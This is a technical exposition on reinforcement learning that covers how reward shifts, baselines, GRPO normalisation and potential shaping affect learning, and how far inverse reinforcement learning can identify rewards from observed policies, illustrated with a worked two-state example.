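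They also tested DQN on two standard control problems. In the valley task, where each step gives −1, adding 1 to the rewards through the potential worked best. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and receives 1 per step, any positive shift left DQN's performance close to zero. A negative shift therefore isn't always better for exploration. Trying everything helps an agent with no guidance, but an agent with a good potential can waste time if optimistic values make it try actions that the potential discourages.

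### Noise in the policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of action values. A simple version gives each action a number called a logit and chooses actions by softmax. After each action, it changes the logits in the direction

reward × gradient of log π(a)

so actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The update uses a single sampled action, so it is a noisy estimate of the gradient of the expected reward.

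Adding c to every reward doesn't change the average update. The extra term is c times the average gradient of log π(a), and

Σₐ π(a) ∇log π(a) = Σₐ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1.

Adding a constant to every reward does change the noise in the policy gradient estimate. Suppose two actions are equally likely and give rewards of 1 and 0. The gradient of log π(a) with respect to the first action's logit is 0.5 if the agent takes the first action and −0.5 if it takes the second.

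| Change to both rewards | Update after first action | Update after second action | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Add 10 | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 27.56 |
| Subtract 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

After adding 10, the agent would need to average 441 times as many samples to estimate the gradient as precisely as before. Both actions now give large positive rewards, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whichever one it takes. With a learning rate of 0.1, trying the worse action once raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.731. Subtracting 0.5 instead makes the gradient estimate the same for both actions, because a below-average reward for the worse action also makes the better action more likely.

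A baseline is a number subtracted from the reward to reduce noise. It can differ between states, but it must not depend on the action the agent sampled. A common choice is an estimate of V(s), and subtracting it from the return gives an estimate of the advantage.

The mean reward is the best baseline in the table, but not in general. Suppose the agent takes the first action with probability 0.8. The gradient of log π(a) is then 0.2 for the first action and −0.8 for the second. Subtracting 0.2 from the rewards gives an update of 0.16 after either action, so the variance is zero. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.8 gives updates of 0.04 and 0.64, with a variance of 0.0576, nine times the variance of 0.0064 without a baseline. The baseline that minimises the variance is an average of the rewards, each weighted by the action's probability times its squared gradient. The rare action gets more weight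 in this average than in the mean because its gradient is much larger.

### Group averages in language-model training

Developers use a similar baseline when they train language models to solve problems with checkable answers. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model produces a group of answers to one prompt, and a checker typically gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The algorithm then computes

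(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

for each answer and uses the result as its advantage. Adding 10 to every reward leaves these advantages exactly the same.

The group mean includes the reward it is subtracted from, so it depends on the sampled action. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this is harmless. With G answers, subtracting the group mean gives (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the mean of the other answers, which is a valid baseline. A slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference.

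Dividing by the standard deviation is more controversial, because the divisor differs between prompts. For example, if four of eight answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and each correct answer gets an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is 0.331 and that answer gets an advantage of 2.65. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as a bias towards prompts that the model almost always gets right or wrong, over those it gets right about half the time.

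Evenly split prompts still have the most influence, despite this bias. Bay and Yearick prove that the whole update for a prompt equals the standard deviation times the difference between the average gradients of the correct and incorrect answers. If that difference is the same for both prompts, one with one correct answer in eight has 66% of the influence of an evenly split one. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it would have 44%.

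The division also changes what the model learns to maximise. With large groups, the updates increase the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts instead of the average of p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.11 on one prompt then counts more than twice as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 on another. If a model cannot improve on every prompt, the division can affect which ones it gets right.

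*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a method called Dr. GRPO, which keeps the subtraction but removes the division by the standard deviation. It also removes the division by the length of each answer. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers did not grow as long during training, and incorrect answers were much shorter. Because both divisions were removed at once, we cannot tell from this test how much the standard deviation mattered. Bay and Yearick found an advantage to dividing by the standard deviation. In their simplified simulation with 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled.

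*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when there are two answers, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards, so rewards of 1 and 0.99 have the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies a different problem, which the division rescales but doesn't remove. Groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong give no update, so the model learns only from mixed groups. Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly 10% of the time and produces two answers per group. Every mixed group has a mean reward of 0.5, so a correct answer gets an advantage of 0.5 before any division, although its true advantage is 0.9. This is compatible with Bay and Yearick's result about the group mean, because that result averages over all groups, including those that give no update.

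### Large offsets

A constant can also make the differences between action values harder to learn. If a designer adds 1,000 to every reward in the running example, the action values in A become 2,002.5 and 2,003. An error of 0.1% is then about 2, which is four times the gap between the actions. The same relative error in the original values would be about 0.003.

Naik and colleagues tested whether subtracting the average reward (centring) helps with this problem. In one task, the agent accepts or rejects jobs for a group of servers and receives a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8 for each accepted job, depending on its priority. They compared Q-learning with and without centring, and measured the typical size of the highest action value in states the agent visited late in training.

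| γ | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 26.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 268 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434 | 0.51 |

Without centring, the agent performed worse as γ approached 1, whereas with centring its performance continued to improve over a wide range of settings. The team then added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. The speed of uncentred Q-learning varied widely across these five versions of the task, while centred Q-learning behaved almost identically in all of them.

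This agent stored its values in a table, which can represent any offset exactly, but it had to learn the offset separately for each entry, starting from zero. Naik and colleagues also tested agents that approximate their values, including neural networks, on tasks such as catching falling fruit and balancing a pendulum. The results were similar, but these agents had to both learn the offset and approximate it, so the experiments do not show how much approximation contributed.

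Centring can fail if the agent learns about one policy while following another, because the average of the observed rewards is then the average for the policy it follows. In a chain of seven states, the policy the agent was learning about earned 0.25 per step on average, but the one it was following earned about 0.5. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.25 in the average shifts the values by 25. Updating the average with the same temporal-difference error that updates the values, as Differential Q-learning does, reduced the error in the average.

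### Learning differences directly

An agent could avoid the offset by never learning absolute values. Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026), in *Relative Value Learning*, train a network to estimate the difference between two states:

Δ(s₁,s₂) = V(s₁) − V(s₂)

The network converts each state into a list of numbers, subtracts one list from the other and takes a weighted sum of the result. Swapping the states therefore always reverses the sign. Subtracting one state's Bellman equation from the other's gives

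Δ(s₁,s₂) = E[r₁ − r₂ + γΔ(s₁′,s₂′)]

where the subscripts indicate which state each reward and next state came from. A constant added to every reward cancels in r₁ − r₂. In the running example, the best policy earns 3 in B and 0 in A, and both actions lead to B, so Δ(B,A) = 3 − 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 3. This is the difference between the optimal values of 6 and 3. The team proves that the equation has only one solution for a given policy.

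The offset reappears when the agent uses these differences to train its policy. The usual estimate of an advantage is r + γV(s′) − V(s), which depends on the level of the values when γ is below 1. The simplest version of the method gives the first state of each recorded sequence a value of zero. If that state is A, A has a relative value of 0 and B has 3. "Stay" then has an estimated advantage of 1 instead of −0.5, and "go" has 1.5 instead of 0. Both are too high by (1 − γ)V(A) = 1.5, so the gap between them is still 0.5.

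This error acts like a badly chosen baseline. It leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, but the gradient's variance grows with the square of the missing value when the offset is large. Höftmann and colleagues therefore compare the starting states of different sequences and give each sequence its own offset. In their tests, performance was usually worse without this step, although agents in some games still learned well.

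The ends of episodes cause a further difficulty. The value of a terminal state is zero by definition, but a network that learns only differences between values has no fixed zero point. When one sequence ends, the method uses that sequence's last reward to estimate the value of the state before the end.

The team tested the method with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, on 49 Atari games with 10 runs per game. It scored higher than standard PPO on 30 games and lower on 19. Some gaps were large. The method averaged about 138,600 in Video Pinball, against 37,400 for standard PPO, but only about 1,200 in Centipede, against 4,400. The results show that an agent can learn well from differences alone, but the experiments did not add constants to the rewards, so they did not test whether the method is less affected by such a shift.

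### Policy invariance in a navigation experiment

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the choice of potential affects learning when every potential preserves the optimal policy. They trained PPO agents to cross a 9 × 9 grid divided by a barrier with a single opening. The barrier was a wall in one task and lava in the other, and stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward. The agents saw only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area around themselves. They ran each combination of task, view and reward 10 times, for a total of 160 runs, and fixed the main comparisons in advance.

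Both main potentials were −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. One used the straight-line distance to the goal and the other the length of the shortest path around obstacles. The table gives the area under the success curve, which is roughly the average success rate over training.

| Barrier and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
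| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The shortest-path potential helped in the lava task, where agents trained without shaping usually failed because they couldn't find the opening. The improvement over no shaping was borderline for agents with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer for those with the smaller view (p = 0.007). Some of the improvement may come from extra information, since the team calculated the potential from a full map that the agents could not see.

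Shaping also increased the number of deaths early in training. With the 7 × 7 view, 53% of early episodes ended in lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 22.5% without shaping. The potential must be zero when an episode ends, so an agent halfway to the goal received a shaping reward of about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. The discounted shaping rewards for a whole episode add up to the same total whether or not the agent dies, so dying is never the best policy. But early in training, the agent responds to the immediate reward because it has not yet learned the value of the later rewards it gives up by dying.

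In principle, good value estimates would remove these effects. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to estimate state values. If the critic has learned the shaped values V − Φ, the estimated advantage of a step is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which is the same as without shaping. Early in training, the critic has not learned these values. Its view may also be too small for it to learn them, since the potential depends on where the agent is in the whole grid.

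In the wall task with the 5 × 5 view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned to reach the goal and moved in loops. The team suspected that a small bonus for standing still was the cause. Since the potential is negative and γ is 0.99, an agent that doesn't move receives (γ − 1)Φ(s), which is 0.01 per step at the starting distance. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more total undiscounted reward than episodes that reached the goal.

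Adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end of an episode turns the bonus for standing still into a penalty. Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran ten more agents with the shifted potential, and two still never learned. The shift also reduced the reward for the final step into the goal by 1, and at 500,000 steps five of the ten agents were succeeding in fewer than 5% of episodes, compared with three before the shift. The bonus therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The critic's limited view may also be a cause, but the team did not test this.

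## Which rewards fit the same behaviour

Transformations that preserve a policy limit what inverse reinforcement learning can discover, even when the observer has the best information possible. Suppose the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor, the agent's rule of choice and the exact policy, and has to work out which rewards are still possible. Knowing the exact policy stands in for having unlimited data because, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, if an agent keeps returning to every state, the fraction of visits on which it takes each action approaches the policy's probability for that action.

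### Trivial explanations of greedy behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) identified the main difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that the observed policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions. In the extreme case, the reward is always zero. All actions are then equally good, so every policy is optimal and the zero reward fits any behaviour. In an endless task, any other constant reward does too.

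Cao and colleagues mention another trivial solution, which gives a positive reward for the observed action in each state and zero for the others. If the positive reward is the same in every state, the observed behaviour is optimal because it earns the maximum reward at every step. This can fail if the rewards differ. In the running example, if "go" in A gives a reward of 100 and "stay" in B gives 1, the agent does better by returning to A for another 100.

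Ng and Russell assumed that the reward depends only on the state. Suppose each step from A gives a reward of x and each step from B gives a reward of y, whichever action the agent chooses. If the agent goes to B and stays there, then V(B) = 2y and V(A) = x + y. Both actions in a state give the same immediate reward, so the agent should choose the one that leads to the more valuable state. The observed policy is optimal whenever 2y ≥ x + y, which simplifies to y ≥ x, so the observer learns only that the reward in B is at least as large as the reward in A.

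Ng and Russell proposed favouring, among the remaining rewards, those that make the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives −1 in A and 1 in B. But rewards of 0 in A and 0.01 in B would explain the behaviour just as well, so the large difference comes from the selection method, not the agent's behaviour.

### All the rewards that fit a greedy policy

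Skalse and colleagues describe the full set of rewards that share the same optimal actions. A new reward function R′ belongs to the set if there is some function Ψ (psi) of the state such that, for every state and action,

E[R′(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that were originally optimal and for no others. They call such a change an optimality-preserving transformation.

We can use the condition to construct rewards that fit the behaviour. We first assign any number Ψ(s) to each state s, then choose rewards so that, for each optimal action in s, the expected reward plus the discounted expected Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s). For every other action, this total must be less than Ψ(s), but the difference can be any size.

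The recipe works because the highest total in each state is Ψ(s). Ψ therefore satisfies the Bellman equation for optimal behaviour, and since that equation has only one solution, Ψ is the new optimal value function. The actions that reach the highest total are the original optimal ones. The recipe also produces every reward function with the same optimal actions, because we can take Ψ to be that function's optimal values.

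For example, take Ψ(A) = 10 and Ψ(B) = 0, and let both suboptimal actions fall short by 1:

| State | Action | Original reward | New reward | New action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| A | go | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | stay | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | back | 0 | −6 | −1 |

The original agent goes to B because it receives a reward of 3 per step there. The new agent goes to B for a single reward of 10 and then receives nothing. Both agents behave identically, although B was originally worth twice as much as A and is now worth less than A.

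Potential shaping doesn't change an action's shortfall, which is how far its value falls below that of the best action in the same state. Doubling the rewards doubles every shortfall. Optimality-preserving transformations can also change each shortfall separately, so you can't tell from a greedy policy how much return a mistake would lose.

The theorem assumes that the agent takes every optimal action with positive probability, so the observer can conclude that an action the agent never takes is suboptimal. Without this assumption, an unused action might be tied for best, and the zero reward would fit again. The theorem also assumes that the agent's action probabilities depend only on which actions are optimal. Otherwise an agent could, in principle, encode its whole reward function in the decimal places of a tie-breaking probability.

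Knowing the exact policy is also a stronger assumption for a greedy agent than for a noisy one. A greedy agent that starts in B stays there, so we can't learn what it would do in A by watching it. The rewards in A can then vary widely, as long as going back to A doesn't become attractive. With the other rewards unchanged, the reward for staying in A could be anything below 6. At 6, staying in A forever would be worth 12, and going back to A would be worth 0.5 × 12 = 6, the same as staying in B.

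### From action values to rewards

If the observer could read the agent's action values directly, almost all of this ambiguity would disappear. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

E[r] = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]

In the running example, this gives the original rewards: 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 for staying in A, 3 − 3 = 0 for going, 6 − 3 = 3 for staying in B and 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 for going back.

The equation determines only the expected reward of each action. If an action can have several outcomes, the reward for one can rise while the reward for another falls, as long as the expected reward stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state. Suppose "go" reaches B with probability 0.8 and leaves the agent in A with probability 0.2. Rewards of 5 for reaching B and −20 for staying in A have an expected value of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0. An agent with these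 rewards has the same action values as one that receives 0 either way, so it behaves the same way.

Rewards for impossible transitions can also be any number, because they don't affect any expected value. For example, "stay" in A never leads to B, so the reward for that transition could be a million.

Skalse and colleagues prove that S′-redistribution is the only ambiguity left when the observer knows the optimal action values, the soft action values or those of any known policy. This ambiguity disappears if the observer can assume that the reward depends only on the state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier analyses missed this structure because they did not let rewards depend on the next state.

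### Recovering rewards from a Boltzmann policy

A Boltzmann policy determines only the differences between action values within each state, so it is less informative than the values themselves. Skalse and colleagues prove that any two reward functions that give the same Boltzmann policy at the same β differ by some combination of potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

In the running example, the observer can start from the advantages already recovered from the policy, −0.5 for "stay" in A, −4.5 for "back" in B and zero for the other two actions. Since Q(s,a) = A(s,a) + V(s), the expected reward is

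E[r] = A(s,a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

V(A) and V(B) can be any two numbers. The formula then gives

- reward for "stay" in A = 0.5V(A) − 0.5
- reward for "go" in A = V(A) − 0.5V(B)
- reward for "stay" in B = 0.5V(B)
- reward for "back" in B = V(B) − 0.5V(A) − 4.5

Here are four of the solutions:

| V(A) | V(B) | A, stay | A, go | B, stay | B, back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
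| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −4.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 4.5 | 10 | 0 | −9.5 |

The first row contains the original rewards, the second uses the advantages as rewards, and the third adds 1 to every reward. In the last row, A is worth more than B, but the agent still leaves A with probability 0.622 and stays in B with probability 0.989.

There are four unknown rewards, but the policy provides only two independent probabilities, one for each state, because the two probabilities in a state must sum to 1. That leaves two free numbers, V(A) and V(B). Cao and colleagues give the general count for rewards that depend on the state and action. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards and n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves n free numbers. For example, 100 states with 10 actions each have 1,000 rewards and 900 independent probabilities, which leaves 100 free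 numbers.

Choosing the free numbers is equivalent to choosing a potential. Going from the rewards in the first row to those in any other row is potential shaping, with Φ(s) equal to the state's value in the first row minus its value in the other row. For the last row, Φ(A) = 3 − 10 = −7 and Φ(B) = 6 − 0 = 6.

The observer can still compare plans that start in the same state, because potential shaping changes their returns by the same amount. In every row of the table, going from A to B and staying there is worth 1 more than staying in A forever. The observer can't compare plans that start in different states, so it can't tell whether the agent would do better starting in A or in B.

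This ambiguity does no harm if the observer only wants to compute an optimal policy for the same environment, since all the remaining rewards lead to the same optimal actions there. In a new environment, they can lead to different optimal actions.

### The formula for entropy-regularised agents

Cao and colleagues study agents that follow a maximal causal entropy policy. They write λ (lambda) for the weight of the entropy bonus, so λ = 1/β. For any policy π that gives every action positive probability, and any function v of the state, they show that exactly one reward function of the state and action makes π optimal and v its soft value function:

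f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

This follows from moving the last two terms to the left, so that the soft action value minus v(s) equals λ log π(a|s). Dividing by λ and taking exponentials gives π(a|s). These probabilities sum to 1, which is the condition for v to be the soft value of each state.

The formula is the same as the one for a Boltzmann agent with optimal action values, except that λ log π(a|s) replaces the advantage. It also has one free number per state. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same transformations connect the possible rewards for both kinds of policy.

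The possible rewards themselves can be different. Suppose an observer sees the Boltzmann policy from the running example but attributes it to an entropy-regularised agent. The logarithms of the probabilities are −0.974 for "stay" and −0.474 for "go" in A, and −0.011 for "stay" and −4.511 for "back" in B. With v(A) = 3 and v(B) = 6, the inferred rewards are:

| Assumed agent | A, stay | A, go | B, stay | B, back |
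|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann with optimal values | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Entropy-regularised | 0.526 | −0.474 | 2.989 | −0.011 |

Changing v cannot make the second row equal the first. No reward function produces this policy under both rules, so the observer needs to know which rule the agent uses.

If we set v to zero everywhere, the reward becomes λ log π(a|s), and an agent can choose actions by comparing immediate rewards alone. Cao and colleagues argue that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly set v to zero. These methods assume that a sequence of actions becomes exponentially more likely as its total reward increases, and treat the action probabilities as if they depended only on immediate rewards. The resulting reward reproduces the behaviour in the original environment, but it represents the agent's concern for the future as a preference for particular actions.

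The formula also shows how potential shaping and S′-redistribution work together. Cao and colleagues note that potential shaping alone does not describe all the rewards that fit a policy in a fixed environment. If an action has several possible outcomes, the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) can differ between them, but a reward that depends only on the state and action can include only the term's average over those outcomes. Replacing the term with this average is an S′-redistribution.

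If a task ends after a fixed number of steps and its rewards may change over time, many rewards still fit the same policy. Even if the observer knows the final reward, one number remains free for each state at each step before the end.

### Why mistakes are informative

An observer can learn more about the rewards from a Boltzmann policy than from an optimal greedy policy. We can derive the greedy policy from the Boltzmann policy by picking the most probable action in each state, but we can't recover the Boltzmann probabilities from the greedy policy.

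The extra information comes from how often the agent makes each mistake. Suppose the reward for staying in A falls from 1 to −0.5, so that staying is worse than going by 2 instead of 0.5. A greedy agent goes to B in either case. A Boltzmann agent with β = 1 goes with probability 0.881 instead of 0.622, so the observer can measure the change. In the recipe for greedy behaviour, the Boltzmann policy with the original reward fixes the two shortfalls at 0.5 and 4.5, and only Ψ(A) and Ψ(B) remain free.

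| What the observer knows | What it determines in the running example | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal action values | All four rewards | 0 |
| Boltzmann policy with known β | The advantages | 2 |
| Greedy policy | Which action is best in each state | 4, two of which must be positive |

The sizes of the differences can also rule out explanations that fit the greedy policy. If the reward depended only on the state, the action leading to B would be better than the action leading to A by γ[V(B) − V(A)] in both states. A Boltzmann agent would then choose the action leading to B with the same probability in each state. The probabilities are 0.622 in A and 0.989 in B, so no reward that depends only on the state fits.

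Randomness in the agent's choices helps the observer only if it depends on the sizes of the differences between action values. An epsilon-greedy agent's mistakes don't depend on these sizes, so its policy leaves the same ambiguity as a greedy policy. The observer must also know how the agent's mistakes depend on its values. If β is unknown, the advantages have an unknown common scale, which adds a third free number.

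In practice, rare mistakes are hard to measure. In 1,000 visits to B, the Boltzmann agent would choose "back" about 11 times, and the standard error of the estimated advantage of "back" would be about 0.3. For "stay", it would be about 0.07 after 1,000 visits to A. With β = 10, the probability of "back" would be about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. By the theorem, the exact policy still determines the advantage, but nobody would observe the mistake, so realistic data would show only that "back" is much worse.

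### The same problem in economics

Economists study a closely related problem called dynamic discrete choice, in which a person repeatedly chooses from a few options and each choice affects what happens later. For example, a researcher may use data on when people retire to infer how much they value work and leisure. In the usual model, each option has a payoff that depends on the person's situation, plus a random amount that only the person can see.

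If the random amounts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities have an exponential form. The person also expects to see new random amounts before each future choice and to pick the best option then. This expectation raises the value of having several good options, as the entropy bonus does. The value of a future state equals the soft value up to a constant, so the model makes the same predictions as entropy-regularised reinforcement learning.

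Rust (1994) showed that many different payoff functions lead to the same choices in dynamic discrete choice models. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly how much the choices leave undetermined. Building on Hotz and Miller (1993), they treated the Bellman equations as conditions that the data must satisfy. Even if researchers know the discount factor and the distribution of the random terms in the payoffs, they must assume a value, often zero, for one option's payoff in each state to recover the other payoffs.

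The same kind of assumption removes the ambiguity for the Boltzmann agent in the running example, but the result depends on which option we choose:

| Assumption | A, stay | A, go | B, stay | B, back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving pays 0 in both states | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Staying pays 0 in both states | 0 | 1 | 0 | −5 |

Under the first assumption, the agent appears to value being in B. Under the second, it appears to like moving from A to B and to dislike moving back. The first assumption happens to recover the original rewards because moving has a reward of 0 in the example. The policy alone does not determine which assumption is correct.

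Rust also found, as did Magnac and Thesmar, that choices alone do not determine the discount factor. For any value of γ, the recovery formula gives rewards that fit the choices. If moving still has a reward of 0, then γ = 0 gives rewards of −0.5 for staying in A and 4.5 for staying in B, while γ = 0.9 gives about 1.63 and 2.37. The agent could be short-sighted and dislike staying in A, or it could be patient and willing to give up a positive reward there for something better later. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by assuming, for instance, that a certain reward is the same in two states, but several discount factors may still fit.

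## What new environments and comparisons add

Different rewards can fit the same Boltzmann policy but have different optimal actions once the environment changes, so an observer who picks one of them arbitrarily may be led to the wrong action.

Suppose A and B are connected by a door that jams, so that "go" now leaves the agent in A. Under the original rewards, the agent should stay, because "stay" gives 1 and "go" gives 0. The advantages, used as rewards, also fit the original behaviour, but they give −0.5 for "stay" and 0 for "go". An agent with these rewards pushes the jammed door forever, missing the return of 2 that staying would earn under the original rewards.

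The disagreement comes down to one number. The formulas that recover rewards from the original Boltzmann policy give

reward for "go" − reward for "stay" = 0.5 − 0.5[V(B) − V(A)]

Since both actions now lead back to A, the agent should stay whenever V(B) − V(A) is greater than 1. This difference is 3 for the original rewards and 0 for the advantages, and the policy does not determine it.

The example is consistent with Ng and colleagues' proof that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are, because their shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. With potentials of 3 in A and 6 in B, a push that leaves the agent in A has a shaping term of 0.5 × 3 − 3 = −1.5, which correctly makes it worse than staying by 1. An observer who writes the reward as a function of state and action alone gives "go" the term 0.5 × 6 − 3 = 0, which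 is correct only while the door works.

Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a model fitted to people's behaviour under one government policy can fail under another, because people make new decisions when the policy changes. Cao and colleagues cite this as a reason to look for the actual rewards, not just a reward that reproduces the observed behaviour.

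### Rewards that depend on the next state

If the reward can depend on the next state, the observer can write the shaping term correctly but still has to assign a reward to pushing the door and remaining in A. That transition never happened in the original environment, so any value for its reward is consistent with the data.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem can be just as bad when every outcome was already possible in the old environment. If the transition probabilities for a state-action pair differ between the old and new environments, then for any number L, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives that pair an expected reward of L in the new environment. One reward function can do this for all the affected state-action pairs at once, with a different L for each.

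For example, suppose "go" used to reach B with probability 0.8 and now does so with probability 0.7, and otherwise leaves the agent in A. Let x be the reward for reaching B and y the reward for remaining in A. The old data require an expected reward of 0, so

0.8x + 0.2y = 0

0.7x + 0.3y = L

The solution is x = −2L and y = 8L. With L = 10, the rewards are −20 and 80, and with L = −10 they are 20 and −80. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions over next states are linearly independent.

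The result covers every data source that an observer could compute from action values, including greedy and Boltzmann policies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that none of these sources can guarantee a reward that transfers to a new environment. But the theorem allows rewards of any size. If the probability falls from 0.8 only to 0.79, then L = 10 requires rewards of −200 and 800. An observer who knew that all rewards lie between −5 and 5 would know that the drop from 0.8 to 0.7 changes the expected reward by at most 0.1 × 10 = 1.

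The theorem also stops applying if the reward depends only on the state and action, since S′-redistribution then disappears. The jammed door example shows that this assumption isn't enough for safe transfer, because potential shaping remains. In a deterministic environment, the action determines the next state, so shaping with any potential still gives a reward that depends only on the state and action. The assumption may also be false, since someone who wants to be on the other side of a door usually gets no reward for pushing it.

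### A second discount factor or a second environment

A single policy doesn't show how much of an action's value comes from its immediate reward and how much from what follows. An agent with the same rewards and a different discount factor combines the two in different proportions. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two such agents, or of two agents with the same rewards in different environments, usually determine the rewards up to one uniform constant. The theorem is about entropy-regularised agents, but the recovery formula has the same form for Boltzmann agents with optimal action values, so the running example can illustrate it.

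With γ = 0.2, staying in A forever is worth 1/0.8 = 1.25 and going to B is worth 0.2 × 3.75 = 0.75, so a patient agent goes and this impatient one should stay. The non-zero advantages are now −0.5 for "go" in A and −3.5 for "back" in B. If W stands for the unknown state values of the second agent, each reward has two formulas:

| Reward | From the policy with γ = 0.5 | From the policy with γ = 0.2 |
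|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.5V(A) − 0.5 | 0.8W(A) |
| A, go | V(A) − 0.5V(B) | W(A) − 0.2W(B) − 0.5 |
| B, stay | 0.5V(B) | 0.8W(B) |
| B, back | V(B) − 0.5V(A) − 4.5 | W(B) − 0.2W(A) − 3.5 |

The rows for staying give W(A) = 0.625V(A) − 0.625 and W(B) = 0.625V(B). Substituting these into the row for "go" gives

0.375[V(B) − V(A)] = 1.125

so V(B) − V(A) = 3. The row for "back" gives the same answer and therefore adds no new restriction. V(A) is still free, and changing it adds the same number, 0.5V(A) − 1.5, to all four original rewards. All the remaining candidates agree that the agent should stay in A when the door jams.

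The repeated answer is a check on whether one reward function can fit both policies. If the advantage of "back" at γ = 0.2 had been −4, the last row would have given V(B) − V(A) = 1.67, and no reward function would have fit both. The observer would then know that the two agents have different rewards or that the model of their choices is wrong.

The jammed door can be the second environment. A Boltzmann agent with β = 1 and γ = 0.5 would push the jammed door with probability 0.269, which gives log-odds of −1 for "go" against "stay". With the door jammed, both actions lead to A, so the reward for "go" must be 1 lower than the reward for "stay". The log-odds in the original environment were 0.5, which is 1.5 higher. This difference must equal γ[V(B) − V(A)], so V(B) − V(A) is again 3.

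In this case, the observer doesn't need to know γ beforehand. The previous calculation gives γ[V(B) − V(A)] = 1.5, and V(B) − V(A) equals x, the reward for staying in B minus the reward for "go". When the door jams, the advantage of "back" changes from −4.5 to −5, so γ[V(B) − V(A)] rises to 2. The agent now stays in A and earns 1 more per step than it would by pushing, so V(B) − V(A) is (x − 1)/(1 − γ). The equations γx = 1.5 and γ(x − 1)/(1 − γ) = 2 have only one solution, γ = 0.5 and x = 3.

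### When a second policy helps

Cao and colleagues call a pair of decision problems value-distinguishing if

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃E[w̃(s′)] for every state and action

is possible only when w or w̃ is constant. The tildes mark the second problem, including the transition probabilities behind its expectation. The left side is the general form of a reward change that leaves the first policy as it was, and the right side does the same for the second policy. The condition therefore means that only a uniform shift can escape both tests.

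The condition fails if, for example, both actions in A lead to B and both actions in B lead to A. The agent's choice then doesn't affect its future states, so the agent compares only the immediate rewards in its current state, whatever γ is. Raising both rewards in B by 100 would not change the agent's behavior under any discount factor, so an observer could not detect the increase from that behavior.

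Even when the condition holds, the second policy may be nearly useless if the two problems are too similar. Cao and colleagues point out that the equations must be well conditioned, so that small errors in the measured policies don't become large errors in the rewards. Suppose the observer records 1,000 choices in A for each agent and estimates V(B) − V(A) from them. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.2, the standard error is about 0.3. With 0.5 and 0.49, the gap between the two agents' log-odds is only 0.03 and must be multiplied by 100 to give V(B) − V(A), so the standard error is about 9. Comparing the working door with the jammed one gives a standard error of about 0.2.

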